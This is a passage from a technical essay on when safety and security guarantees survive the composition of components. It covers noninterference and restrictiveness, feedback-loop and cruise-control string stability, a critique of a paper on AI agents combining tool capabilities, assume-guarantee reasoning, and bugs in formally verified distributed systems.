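Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for systems that handle both secret and public information. If we delete the secret inputs from any run, the public outputs must stay the same. Someone who sees only the public outputs then learns nothing about the secret inputs. Noninterference compares one run with another, whereas a safety or liveness property is true or false of a single run.

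Their definition makes sense only if a system's inputs fully determine its outputs. Deducibility security is one generalisation to systems that can behave differently on the same inputs. It requires every possible sequence of secret inputs to be consistent with whatever public events an observer sees.

In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) examined whether such guarantees survive composition. A later report he co-wrote with Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, gives a counterexample for deducibility security. System A receives and sends secret messages. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then "odd" or "even" depending on how many secret messages it has handled. Because A sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times, an observer who sees "odd" can't tell how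 many messages came in. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of announcing it.

Suppose an engineer connects the two systems so that each sends its secret messages to the other, and A sends its "stop" to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If A sends two messages and B sends one, both systems count three and announce "odd". But if A also receives one secret input from outside, it counts four and announces "even" while B still announces "odd". An observer who sees different announcements knows that a secret input has arrived, which neither system would have revealed alone.

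The leak depends on messages going both ways. If B sent its secret messages somewhere else, they would affect only B's count, and nobody could infer anything from a difference between the announcements. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference carries over when there is no feedback between components. They also gave a method of connecting components that preserves noninterference even with feedback.

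McCullough's own remedy was to require more of each component. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a property called restrictiveness. Let us say that two states look alike if they differ only in secret information. A component is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

- It can accept any input at any time.
- If two states look alike, inputs that differ only in their secret part lead to states that still look alike.
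- If two states look alike, any output possible from one has a publicly identical counterpart from the other, and the states still look alike afterwards.

System B breaks the second condition. A secret input just before "stop" changes "odd" to "even", and B has no opportunity to mask the change by sending a message of its own.

The proof that two restrictive components remain restrictive when combined works by tracing how messages affect their states. Two joint states look alike if both components' states do. After an input from outside, each component's states still look alike. If one component sends the other a message, it can send a publicly identical one from the look-alike state, and the receiver's states still look alike as well. The pair is therefore restrictive, and adding components one at a time extends the result to any number.

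Brackin and colleagues note that restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property for the deterministic systems that Goguen and Meseguer studied. The counterexample works only because the two systems can behave in more than one way. Restrictiveness rejects some components that leak nothing on their own, such as B, so designers who adopt it give up those components to get a guarantee about the combination.

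In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld write that many practical tools, such as Jif, FlowCaml and SPARK Examiner, enforce a weaker form of noninterference that ignores what people can learn when a program stops making progress. They show that programs can each satisfy this condition but violate it when they run side by side and all keep getting their turn. Suppose two programs read the same secret bit. The first prints "a" if the bit is 0 and otherwise hangs, and the second prints "b" if the bit is 1 and otherwise hangs. Each program satisfies the condition alone, because the bit affects only whether it prints or hangs, which the condition ignores. Together they always print exactly one letter, which reveals the bit.

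### When a loop calms down

Physical systems need a different kind of guarantee, because engineers can only limit how much disturbances grow, not keep them out. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a disturbance. A component with a gain of 2 can double a disturbance, and one with a gain of 0.5 at least halves it.

Suppose two components with gains *g*₁ and *g*₂ form a loop, so that each one's output is the other's input. A disturbance of size *d* reaches the first component from outside. If *x* and *y* are the sizes of the disturbances that the first and second components pass on, then

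*x* ≤ *g*₁(*y* + *d*) and *y* ≤ *g*₂*x*

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives *x* ≤ *g*₁*g*₂*x* + *g*₁*d*. If *g*₁*g*₂ is less than 1, it follows that

*x* ≤ *g*₁*d* / (1 − *g*₁*g*₂)

The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains to be less than 1. With gains of 2 and 0.4, the product is 0.8, and the first component passes on at most 2/0.2 = 10 times the original disturbance. So the loop is stable even though one of its components amplifies. If the second gain rises to 0.55, the product is 1.1 and the calculation gives no limit. The loop can then become unstable, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker and the sound gets louder on each trip round the loop until it becomes a howl.

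Stability is therefore not compositional, but engineers can measure each component's gain separately and multiply the results. A product below one is sufficient for a feedback loop to be stable, but not necessary, because disturbances can cancel each other out if they return at the right moment. The test also requires a gain that holds for disturbances of every size. This is a problem for servers and clients that retry requests, which absorb small surges but can destabilise each other after large ones.

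### A line of cars

Disturbances can grow even without a loop. In a single lane of cars, for example, each car might respond only to the car ahead. Each returns to a steady speed after a disturbance, but first slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead did. If the leader slows by 1 mph, the *n*th follower slows by 1.1ⁿ mph, which is 2.6 mph for the tenth follower, 6.7 mph for the twentieth and 45 mph for the fortieth.

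Every car in this line eventually settles, whatever the line's length, so in one sense stability carries over. But in a long enough line, the dip will exceed any fixed limit. If each car passed on 0.9 times the dip instead, the twentieth follower would slow by only 0.12 mph. A line is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they travel along it.

Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give exact conditions for small disturbances. They write a car's acceleration as the sum of three terms: *a* times the error in its gap to the car ahead, *b* times the error in its own speed, and *c* times the error in the speed of the car ahead. A car settles behind a steady leader if *a* is positive and *b* is negative. String stability also requires

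*b*² − *c*² ≥ 2*a*

In a simple model where each car ignores the speed of the car ahead (*c* = 0), the time gap between cars must be at least twice the time a car takes to adjust its speed, or disturbances will grow as they pass from car to car. A car that needs one second to adjust and follows 1.5 seconds behind would settle, but it would amplify disturbances.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. The manufacturers' software is secret, so the researchers fitted a mathematical model to how each car followed another. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

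Their published numbers allow a rough check. For one sedan at its shortest distance, *a* is 0.052, *b* is about −0.381 and *c* is 0.338. The car settles, since *a* is positive and *b* is negative. But *b*² − *c*² is 0.031, and string stability requires at least 0.104. This calculation also ignores a sensor delay of nearly a second.

The researchers then put seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car travelling at 50 mph. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last car slowed by 25 mph. The slowdown grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The last car fell below the 25 mph minimum for its cruise control, which switched off and returned control to the driver. The fitted model had predicted that this car would slow only to about 33 mph, so the tests on pairs of cars had underestimated the danger in a line.

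Later road tests mostly had similar results. In their review, Korbmacher and colleagues describe tests of five cars in Sweden and ten in Hungary, both of which found string instability. In another test, on public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked collisions. They conclude that commercial systems are not string stable because manufacturers put comfort first, which makes the cars respond slowly. They also cite evidence that longer time gaps improve stability. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* that current cars may lack even platoon stability, a simpler property that concerns a finite group of cars behind a leader.

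Gunter and colleagues cautioned that human drivers might amplify disturbances even more. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), however, a line of 25 human-driven cars damped disturbances, while a simulated line of cars using ACC, with settings from Gunter's work, developed six stop-and-go waves. This compares real drivers with simulated machines, and other experiments suggest the opposite. Korbmacher and colleagues cite one in which 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

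Zhou and colleagues associate the waves with the rigid uniformity of the automated cars. Uniformity alone can't explain them, because a line of identical cars that each pass on 0.9 times a disturbance would damp it well. But identical cars do share any range of frequencies they amplify. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, modelled lines of 100 vehicles, some automated and some human-driven. They found the strongest amplification where automated vehicles were numerous and bunched together, while alternating the two types partly interrupted it.

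In the worst of these mixes, at 10 metres a second, about one line in twenty amplified a disturbance 3.5 times or more. At 30 metres a second, the corresponding amplification stayed below about 1.05 times. Amplification by a factor of 3.5 over 100 vehicles is about 1.3 percent per vehicle, which would be very hard to detect in a road test of two cars.

Cars that communicate by radio can avoid amplifying disturbances. Korbmacher and colleagues report a test in which four cars amplified them with ordinary adaptive cruise control but not when they exchanged data. Stability still depends on the time gap between cars. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulated controller that was string unstable at a gap of 0.2 seconds and stable at 0.5. In *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning*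 (2025), each car responds to the two cars ahead of it, and the design limits the gain for each of those two to one half, so the sum can't exceed 1.

Another option is to accept some amplification and keep the line of cars short. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) prioritizes small gaps over string stability and measures how much harder each car must brake or accelerate than the one in front of it. Engineers can calculate from this how many cars can follow before the last one reaches its physical limits.

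### A forbidden result that needs two ingredients

Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) makes a much broader claim about composition. The paper is about AI agents that combine software tools, but its theorem covers any components that pool their capabilities. Spera describes a system by a list of capabilities and a list of rules under which having certain capabilities gives access to others. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything reachable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a component counts as safe if the closure of its capabilities contains none of them.

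The counterexample needs three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and a forbidden one, *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. For example, *u*₁ could be reading customers' records, *u*₂ sending email outside the company, and *f* leaking the records. A component with only *u*₁ is safe, and so is one with only *u*₂, but the two components together can reach *f*.

If every rule needs just one capability, combining components can't let the system reach anything that no component could reach alone. Anything the combined system can reach traces back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, and whichever component had that capability could have reached the same result by itself.

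Spera concedes that the underlying point "is not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have studied rules of this kind since the 1970s, and security engineers have known for decades that attackers can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. He says he contributes a precise account of the problem for AI agents and methods for checking them.

Checking a particular combination is easy, since the time to compute a closure grows in proportion to the size of the rule list. Spera also states two hardness results, but both are wrong as written unless some widely believed conjectures about computation are false.

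Many processors working in parallel can efficiently decide whether joint rules add anything new to a set of capabilities. They first apply only the rules that need a single capability, then look for a joint rule whose required capabilities are all present and whose result is missing. Spera's first claim, that this problem is P-complete, is therefore very probably wrong, because dividing a P-complete problem among many processors is not expected to speed it up much. Spera's argument does work for a different question, whether a set can reach one particular capability.

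The second result concerns minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one capability is removed. Spera states that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable as far as anyone knows. But his own fast method can recognise one by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure without each member in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes 11 quick computations. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be impractical because there may be too many. If reaching *f* requires one capability from each of 30 pairs, there are 2³⁰ such sets, more than a billion.

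Another theorem in the paper, that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, is false for the paper's own example. Adding *u*₁ or *u*₂ alone to an empty set gives one capability, but adding both gives three. None of these mistakes affects the counterexample.

To find out how common joint rules are in practice, Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using tools, from two public collections. In 42.6 percent of the records, at least one step needed several earlier results together (47.4 percent in one collection and 36.5 percent in the other). The same team processed both collections, and Spera lists two more as pending. The 42.6 percent includes harmless joint dependencies, such as the one in his trip-booking example, where reserving a flight requires both a price and a visa check. It therefore estimates how often the theorem's precondition occurs, not how often safe components combine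 into something dangerous.

In the theorem, a component is safe if it cannot reach a forbidden capability alone. This definition ignores other components, so it should not be expected to protect against them. A stricter definition does survive combination. Suppose engineers extend the list of forbidden capabilities until every rule that leads to one also requires one. If no component starts with a forbidden capability, no combination of components can ever reach one, because the first to appear would have to come from a rule that already required another. Spera's conclusion that no amount of care in designing components can give a guarantee about the system is therefore too strong.

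In the example, it is enough to forbid reading customers' records as well as leaking them. The guarantee then holds for any number of components, but the company can no longer use a component that reads the records for a good reason. Like restrictiveness, this approach excludes components that would have been harmless alone. Designers also need a complete list of rules, but they can't write a rule for a joint effect that nobody has thought of.

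### What carries over

| Guarantee | Does it carry over? | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that a component keeps whatever it receives | Yes | Covers only that component's own behaviour |
| Linearizability | Yes | Covers single operations, not sequences of them |
| Serializability | No | Needs a central scheduler or compatible protocols |
| Freedom from deadlock | No | Needs a shared rule, such as taking locks in a fixed order |
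| Noninterference | Without feedback | Can fail when messages go both ways |
| Restrictiveness | Yes | Rejects some components that are secure alone |
| Settling on stable internet routes | No | Holds under Gao and Rexford's conditions |
| Stability in a loop | Not by itself | Holds if the product of the gains is less than 1 |
| Limited disturbances in a line of cars of any length | Not from settling alone | Holds if no car amplifies what it receives |
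| Inability to reach a forbidden capability | No | Holds if every rule needs only one capability, or with a suitably extended forbidden list |

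## Can proofs about components be joined into a proof about the system?

Most of the guarantees in that table survive only if the other components behave in a certain way. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) note that a component often has a property only in particular surroundings. Engineers can still use such a guarantee if they write down what it requires of the surroundings and then prove that the other components provide it. This method, assume-guarantee reasoning, joins two proofs in its simplest form:

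- Component M₁ has property P whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A.
- Component M₂ satisfies A, whatever M₁ does.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ have P when they run together. The method avoids state explosion if A is much simpler than M₂. Suppose each component has 1,000 states, and a checker needs five states to track whether A still holds. Each proof then covers at most 5,000 combinations, whereas M₁ and M₂ together have a million.

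### Two Enactors and a false assumption

We can apply this to two of the Enactors that updated DynamoDB's address before the October 2025 outage. Let P be the property that Enactor 1's clean-up never deletes the plan in force. Let A be the assumption that Enactor 2 never replaces the plan in force with an older one.

Enactor 1 satisfies P whenever A holds. It deletes only plans older than the one it has just applied. After that, only Enactor 2 can change the plan in force, and under A it can only replace it with a newer one. The plan in force is therefore always too new for Enactor 1 to delete.

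However, Enactor 2 does not satisfy A, because Enactor 1 may install a newer plan between Enactor 2's age check and its write. An engineer who knew that other components could change the plan at any time could find this problem by examining Enactor 2 alone, without considering the clean-up.

It would have been enough to make the weaker assumption that Enactor 2 never installs a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete. The designers relied on this, but the code did not enforce it. In the mailing-list discussion *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, Felipe (2025) suggested that checking and updating DNS records in separate steps had worked for so long that nobody expected trouble.

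If the age check were part of the same atomic step as the write, Enactor 2 would satisfy A regardless of what Enactor 1 did, and the proof would work. Since the Enactors run the same program, swapping their names in the proof would prove the same thing about Enactor 2's clean-up.

### Interference freedom and rely-guarantee

Susan Owicki and David Gries developed an earlier way of joining proofs in the 1970s. The engineer first proves each program correct separately, noting what must be true before and after each step. The engineer then checks that no step of one program can make any of another program's notes false, a condition called interference freedom.

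Suppose a shared total starts at 0, program A adds 1 to it, and program B adds 2, each in a single atomic step.

| Program | Total before its step | Total after its step |
|---|---|---|
| A adds 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 |
| B adds 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |

If A takes its step before B, the total must fit both "0 or 2" and "0 or 1", so it is 0. A changes it to 1, which still fits B's note, "0 or 1". If B has already finished, the total must fit both "0 or 2" and "2 or 3", so it is 2. A changes it to 3, which still fits B's note, "2 or 3". B's step passes the same two checks against A's notes. Once both programs have finished, the total must be 3, the only value that fits both "1 or 3" and "2 or 3".

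The number of checks grows far more slowly than the number of joint states. Ten programs with ten steps each have 100 steps in total, and each step needs checking against roughly 90 notes in the other programs. That makes about 9,000 checks, whereas ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states.

But nobody can make these checks until all the programs exist. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), considered this unacceptable for large projects, because a late check might expose a mistaken assumption that a lot of work already depended on. He proposed adding two conditions to each program's specification before anyone writes the program. A rely-condition states what changes to shared data the program must tolerate from others, and a guarantee-condition limits the changes it may make itself. The programs can work together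 if each one's guarantee-condition implies the rely-conditions of all the others.

In one of his examples, several programs search different parts of a list for the first entry with some property. Suppose the list has ten entries. The programs share a number *T*, which starts at 11 to show that they have found nothing yet. Each program relies on its part of the list staying the same and on *T* never going up. Each guarantees that it will change *T* only by lowering it to the position of an entry with the property.

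These conditions are compatible because each program only ever lowers *T* and none can change the list. Programmers can therefore write the searches independently. Each search only has to ensure that *T* ends up no higher than the position of the first match in its own part. This stays true while the other searches continue, because *T* never goes up. When all the searches have finished, *T* is the position of the first match in the whole list, however many programs took part.

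Suppose a program finds a match at position 7 and reads *T* as 11. Before it writes 7, another program lowers *T* to 4. Writing 7 would now raise *T*, so the program would break its guarantee in the same way as the delayed Enactor. Jones solves this by having a separate program control *T*, handling one request at a time and ignoring any number that isn't lower than the current one.

Jones acknowledged that in 1983 the method covered only a narrow class of problems and did not yet handle deadlock. Some design changes also required repeating the proof that the conditions were compatible. In another version of the search, he replaced *T* with two numbers, one for each of two programs. Each program then relied on the other not to change its number, a condition that could not have been stated when there was only one number.

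### Promises that depend on each other

In the proof about the Enactors, A had to hold whatever Enactor 1 did. Often neither component can give such an unconditional guarantee. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport point out in *Composing Specifications* that a component has to work properly only if its surroundings do, and that those surroundings include the other components. If M₁ meets its specification provided M₂ does, and M₂ meets its specification provided M₁ does, the argument that both will is circular, and it is sometimes valid and sometimes not.

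*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the number *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. Both numbers start at 0.

| Promise about *c* | Promise about *d* | Does each program keep its promise if the other does? | Do both promises hold together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* is always 0 | *d* is always 0 | Yes | Yes |
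| *c* is eventually 1 | *d* is eventually 1 | Yes | No |

One program copies *d* to *c*, and the other copies *c* to *d*. If *d* is always 0, the first program keeps *c* at 0, and the second likewise keeps *d* at 0 if *c* is always 0. If *d* eventually becomes 1 and stays 1, the first program eventually makes *c* equal to 1. But when the two run together, they copy 0 back and forth forever.

"Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a particular moment. If either promise failed, one program would have to break its promise first, while the other was still keeping its own. But each program keeps its promise as long as the other does, so neither can be first, and both promises hold. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, so there is no moment when a program first breaks it. Each program can wait for the other forever, and Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

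The safety argument also depends on exactly what each program is required to do. Suppose each must keep its number at 0 forever only if the other does. One program could then change its number to 1 for no reason, and the other could copy that 1 a moment later. Neither would have violated its requirement, because neither number stayed at 0 forever. Abadi and Lamport close this gap by requiring a component's guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. If both numbers have stayed at 0 up to some step, both must then stay at 0 for one more step, and so on forever.

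A more useful example from Abadi and Lamport splits Euclid's method between two programs. One subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and the other subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. In a variant, the first program copies *b* and uses the copy in a later step. This resembles the Enactors' mistake, since *b* may change in between. Suppose *a* is 12 and *b* is 16. The first program copies 16, and the second then lowers *b* to 4. The first program does nothing with the outdated copy, because 12 is not larger than 16, and it copies 4 on its next round.

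The first program can safely use an old copy of *b* because the second program changes *b* only when *b* is larger than *a*. When *a* is larger, *b* doesn't change until the first program has finished its subtraction. The second program can safely use an old copy of *a* for the same reason. The argument is circular, since each program relies on a guarantee about when the other changes its variable, but it is valid because both guarantees are safety properties. Whether a gap between checking and acting is dangerous therefore depends on what the other components may do during the gap.

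The server and the retrier in a retry storm had liveness guarantees. Each would eventually settle if the other behaved well, but after a large surge neither did. To combine liveness guarantees safely, engineers need an order in which components can meet them without waiting on each other in a circle. Gao and Rexford's proof about internet routes uses such an order: networks settle first from customers up to providers, then from providers down to customers.

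Even a valid rule for joining proofs may be too weak for a particular system. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* examines several rules that people have used successfully on large systems and finds true statements about pairs of components, mostly liveness properties, that the rules cannot prove. The counterexamples are quite simple, so this limit could matter in practice.

### Who finds the assumptions?

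Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces a search through joint states with a search for a good assumption A about M₂. A must be strong enough that M₁ has the property whenever A holds, but weak enough that M₂ satisfies A. If A describes M₂ in every detail, the proof about M₁ is as much work as checking the whole system.

Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that its success depended critically on constructing suitable "abstraction modules", which are simplified stand-ins for other parts of the system.

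Computers can also look for assumptions. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes a tool that starts with a rough guess and improves it using counterexamples. If M₁ can violate the property even when its surroundings fit the guess, the guess allows too much, and the tool tightens it. If M₂ does something the guess forbids, the tool tests whether M₁ would violate the property in that situation. If so, the system has a real fault. Otherwise the guess was too strict, and the tool loosens it.

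Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested whether automated assume-guarantee methods beat checking the whole system at once. They took a set of systems and properties and tried every way of dividing each system into two groups of components (511 ways for a system of ten), using two different verification tools. They then made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated components. The assume-guarantee method could handle larger systems than a check of the whole in only a few cases, and even then the systems were only a few sizes larger.

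The researchers called these results discouraging. The study tried every way of dividing the systems in two, so an unlucky choice of division can't explain the results. It did not cover divisions into more groups, or assumptions written by someone who knew the design. Păsăreanu and colleagues, including Cobleigh, were more positive, finding that checking parts with learned assumptions can scale significantly better than checking the whole system. Both findings could be true if only a minority of systems divide neatly.

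A person may also find a kind of assumption that these tools do not look for. For example, the short sentence "The number of the plan in force never goes down" covers any number of Enactors. An automatically learned assumption describes which sequences of events are allowed in one particular model, and it may grow as the model does. But people find assumptions like the one about plan numbers only if they understand why the design works.

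### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Despite these difficulties, researchers have built entire distributed systems with computer-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, keep identical copies of a service on several computers so that the service survives if some crash. The copies stay identical because the computers agree on one order for all the commands they receive. IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol to reach this agreement, and Verdi uses Raft.

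Verdi's developers wrote functions that convert a system designed for easy conditions into one that works in harder ones, for example by resending lost messages. They proved that each conversion preserves the system's behaviour, so a proof for the easy conditions also holds in the harder ones. Such proofs take a lot of work. Slides from a University of Washington course list about 1,000 lines of program for Verdi's version of Raft, 5,000 lines of proof for linearizability and 30,000 for the property that all copies apply the same commands, with some proofs still unfinished. That is about 35 lines of proof for each line of program. Verdi's version ran about 10 percent slower than a similar unverified system.

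The proofs cover only part of what runs on each computer. The verified program relies on assumptions about the network, the disk and the operating system, and interacts with all three through a thin layer of unverified code called a shim. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in more than eight months of searching IronFleet, Verdi and a third verified system, the data store Chapar.

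| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A Verdi server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces, because the shim expected all of it at once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover, the program that checks proofs, had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet passed verification even after the researchers removed its protection against duplicate requests |

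None of the bugs was in the protocols, the part people find hardest to get right. The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had many more features and users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs fits how verification works, because a verified program can lack a property its developers have proved only if the program contains a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

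Most of the shim bugs were false assumptions of the kind described above. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network, but the servers sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If the network delivered an old update twice, a server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A reader could then see the reply to a message but not the message itself, which Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out. The developers correctly answered that the guarantee held as long as communication had the properties stated in the proof, but their own shim did not provide those properties.

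Other assumptions appeared nowhere in the proofs. If a Verdi server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The crash happened in verified code, which met its specification but used more memory than the computer allowed. The lagging server could then crash each new leader.

Even the verification tools failed because of how their parts interacted. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The build tool should have detected this crash, but it stopped reading the verifier's output after the line that gave the number of errors, which did not include crashes. Together, these mistakes let any program pass verification, including one that stated a falsehood.

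The dispute over IronFleet's specification was about what the system should do. A client that gets no answer resends its request, and the server has to recognise the duplicate, or it might add one to a counter twice. IronFleet's program did this correctly. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require duplicate detection. The developers replied that they had known this and did not regard duplicate detection as part of linearizability. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

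The sample is small, with 16 bugs across three research prototypes. The bugs were in specifications, shims and supporting tools, which typically had only a few hundred lines each. Tests aimed at those parts could detect 13 of the 16. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and the researchers found no shim bugs in it.

### A proved protocol and its implementations

Companies more often take a protocol that somebody else has proved correct and write their own program for it. Raft has a handwritten proof, a proof checked by computer and a published guide for programmers. Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that Antithesis, which sells a testing service, has still found bugs in every implementation it has tested. In each case, the computers could apply different commands, which Raft is designed to prevent.

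The most detailed example is HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure products depend on. Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each. Every command in a computer's log is labeled with the term in which a leader added it. The protocol's proof assumes that each computer handles one event at a time. HashiCorp's program mostly works this way, but it handles heartbeats, the leader's regular signals, in a separate thread, presumably to respond quickly.

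A heartbeat can also signal that a new term has begun. Suppose computer A is still acting as leader of term 5 after the others have elected B as leader of term 6. A receives a command from a client and prepares to add it to the log. At that moment B's heartbeat arrives, and the separate thread changes A's term number to 6. A then labels its command "term 6" and sends it to the other computers. B adds a different command at the same position, also labelled "term 6". The protocol treats two entries with the same position and term as identical, so the computers do not detect that their logs differ.

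Antithesis has a commercial interest in finding bugs that proofs miss, but its account of this one is detailed enough for others to check. The bug arose because HashiCorp's programmers broke an assumption of the Raft proof when they tried to make the program more responsive, not because the proof was at fault. Amazon's DNS code had similarly come to differ from a correct design. Proving a protocol correct gives little assurance about a program unless someone also checks that the program meets the proof's assumptions.

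### Formal methods in industry

Most companies that use formal methods check models of their designs, which takes much less work than proving their code correct. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) describe how Amazon's engineers used TLA+ on ten large systems. Engineers learned the language in two or three weeks, and the specifications listed in the paper are between about 100 and 940 lines long.

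Engineers had already tested DynamoDB's system for copying data between computers extensively, using simulated network faults. Its designer had also written detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. Checking a TLA+ model then revealed three more bugs, which could take as many as 35 steps to trigger. One of them could have lost customers' data. Models also let engineers try changes they would otherwise have considered too risky, such as removing locks.

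Newcombe and colleagues say that engineers usually design for the case where everything works and then try to imagine what might go wrong. With TLA+, they instead start by writing down what must go right, including everything the system needs from its surroundings (for example, "if a process has not restarted, it still has the data it stored"). The model checker then tries every combination of the crashes, network errors and operator actions that the engineers included.

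Showing that a design works if its stated assumptions hold amounts to the first half of an assume-guarantee proof. Other people have to make sure that the assumptions hold. Engineers also learn only about the properties they check. One Amazon team became more confident after modeling part of a lock manager, but missed a liveness bug because nobody had checked liveness. Newcombe and colleagues also knew of no feasible way to predict the lasting slowdowns that retries can cause.

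Ten years later, Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, described a wider range of methods. Many engineers had struggled with TLA+ because it resembles mathematics more than programming. Amazon therefore adopted P, an existing language in which engineers describe a system as a set of communicating state machines, and has developed it further since 2019. A tool released in 2023 checks logs from a running system against its P model. This can reveal that a program departs from its model, but only in the runs that engineers recorded.

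Amazon reserves full proofs for components where a mistake would be especially serious. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how Amazon's engineers spent four years building a new version of the program that decides, a billion times a second, whether to allow a request to AWS. They used formal verification to make sure the new version behaved the same as the old one. The old behaviour was a practical specification because customers already depended on it, but any mistakes in the old rules would have carried over.

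Models can also help after a failure. *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2023) analyses a 28-day problem in Microsoft's Azure. A dispatcher program stored a task's details in the Cosmos DB database, then sent the task's number to a worker program through a queue. When the worker looked up the details, it sometimes could not find them. The problem lasted so long partly because the failures affected only one type of request and hardly changed the overall error rate.

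The dispatcher, the queue and the database all worked as designed. Cosmos DB keeps copies of its data on many servers and treats a write as complete when most of them have it. In the setting that Azure's engineers used, a program is guaranteed to see another's latest writes only if the two share an identifier called a session token. The worker's code relied on being able to read anything written before the message was sent, but the dispatcher had never passed on its token, so the worker might read from a server that had not yet received the details.

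This false assumption caused little trouble until engineers made the system faster and workers began looking up details before all the servers had them. Microsoft stopped the failures by undoing the speed improvements and, without a clear explanation, planned a redesign that would take several years. Hackett and colleagues reproduced the failure in about one working day, using their existing model of Cosmos DB. When they changed their model so that the dispatcher sent its token with the task, the model checker found no more failures. The model covered only a single task with one dispatcher and one worker, so it supports this repair but doesn't show that the rest of the service is correct.

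### What cheaper proofs would change

Brooker and Desai expected that AI assistants would soon help developers write formal models and specifications, which would make these methods available to many more engineers. Demirbas and Amazon's engineers have since used such assistants on models of Amazon's DNS system.

AI is especially well suited to finding invariants and assumptions because a computer can check its suggestions. P's documentation describes a proof tool whose users must supply their assumptions about the system and a suitable invariant. A separate program then checks that every possible event preserves the invariant and that the invariant implies the specification. If an AI system proposes a wrong invariant, the check fails and the engineer loses only some time. If people did not have to write the proofs, it would matter much less that Verdi needs 35 lines of proof for each line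 of its program.

If proofs took less work, engineers could also verify more of the code around a protocol. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that proving the communication code correct would have prevented about half of the shim bugs. But each proof depends on an accurate description of the next layer down. One of Chapar's bugs occurred because a standard library kept part of a failed message and added it to a later one. The library's documentation didn't mention this behavior, so a proof based on the documentation would have missed the bug.

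No checker can tell whether a specification describes the right behaviour, but faster verification makes it easier to test one. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes random changes to a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes after losing a feature, and a person recognises that people need that feature, the specification has a gap. For three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that removed the protection against duplicates without failing verification. That many attempts take a lot of computing when each one is slow, but they become practical as verification gets faster.

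A model's accuracy is similarly hard to check from the model alone. Even a correct proof about ChatGPT's atomic version of the DNS model would not have revealed the race condition. Engineers can compare a model with their own code, but they usually can't see inside the services they buy. Hackett and colleagues suggest that the developers of such services publish models of the services' behavior. Customers could then check their assumptions against what the service guarantees, as the team at Azure could have done with Cosmos DB before speeding up its own system.

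## What can be done when the whole system cannot be proved safe?

Most large networks run without any proof about the system as a whole, so their operators have to rely on testing and on measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong. A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than people often assume.

### What a clean record supports

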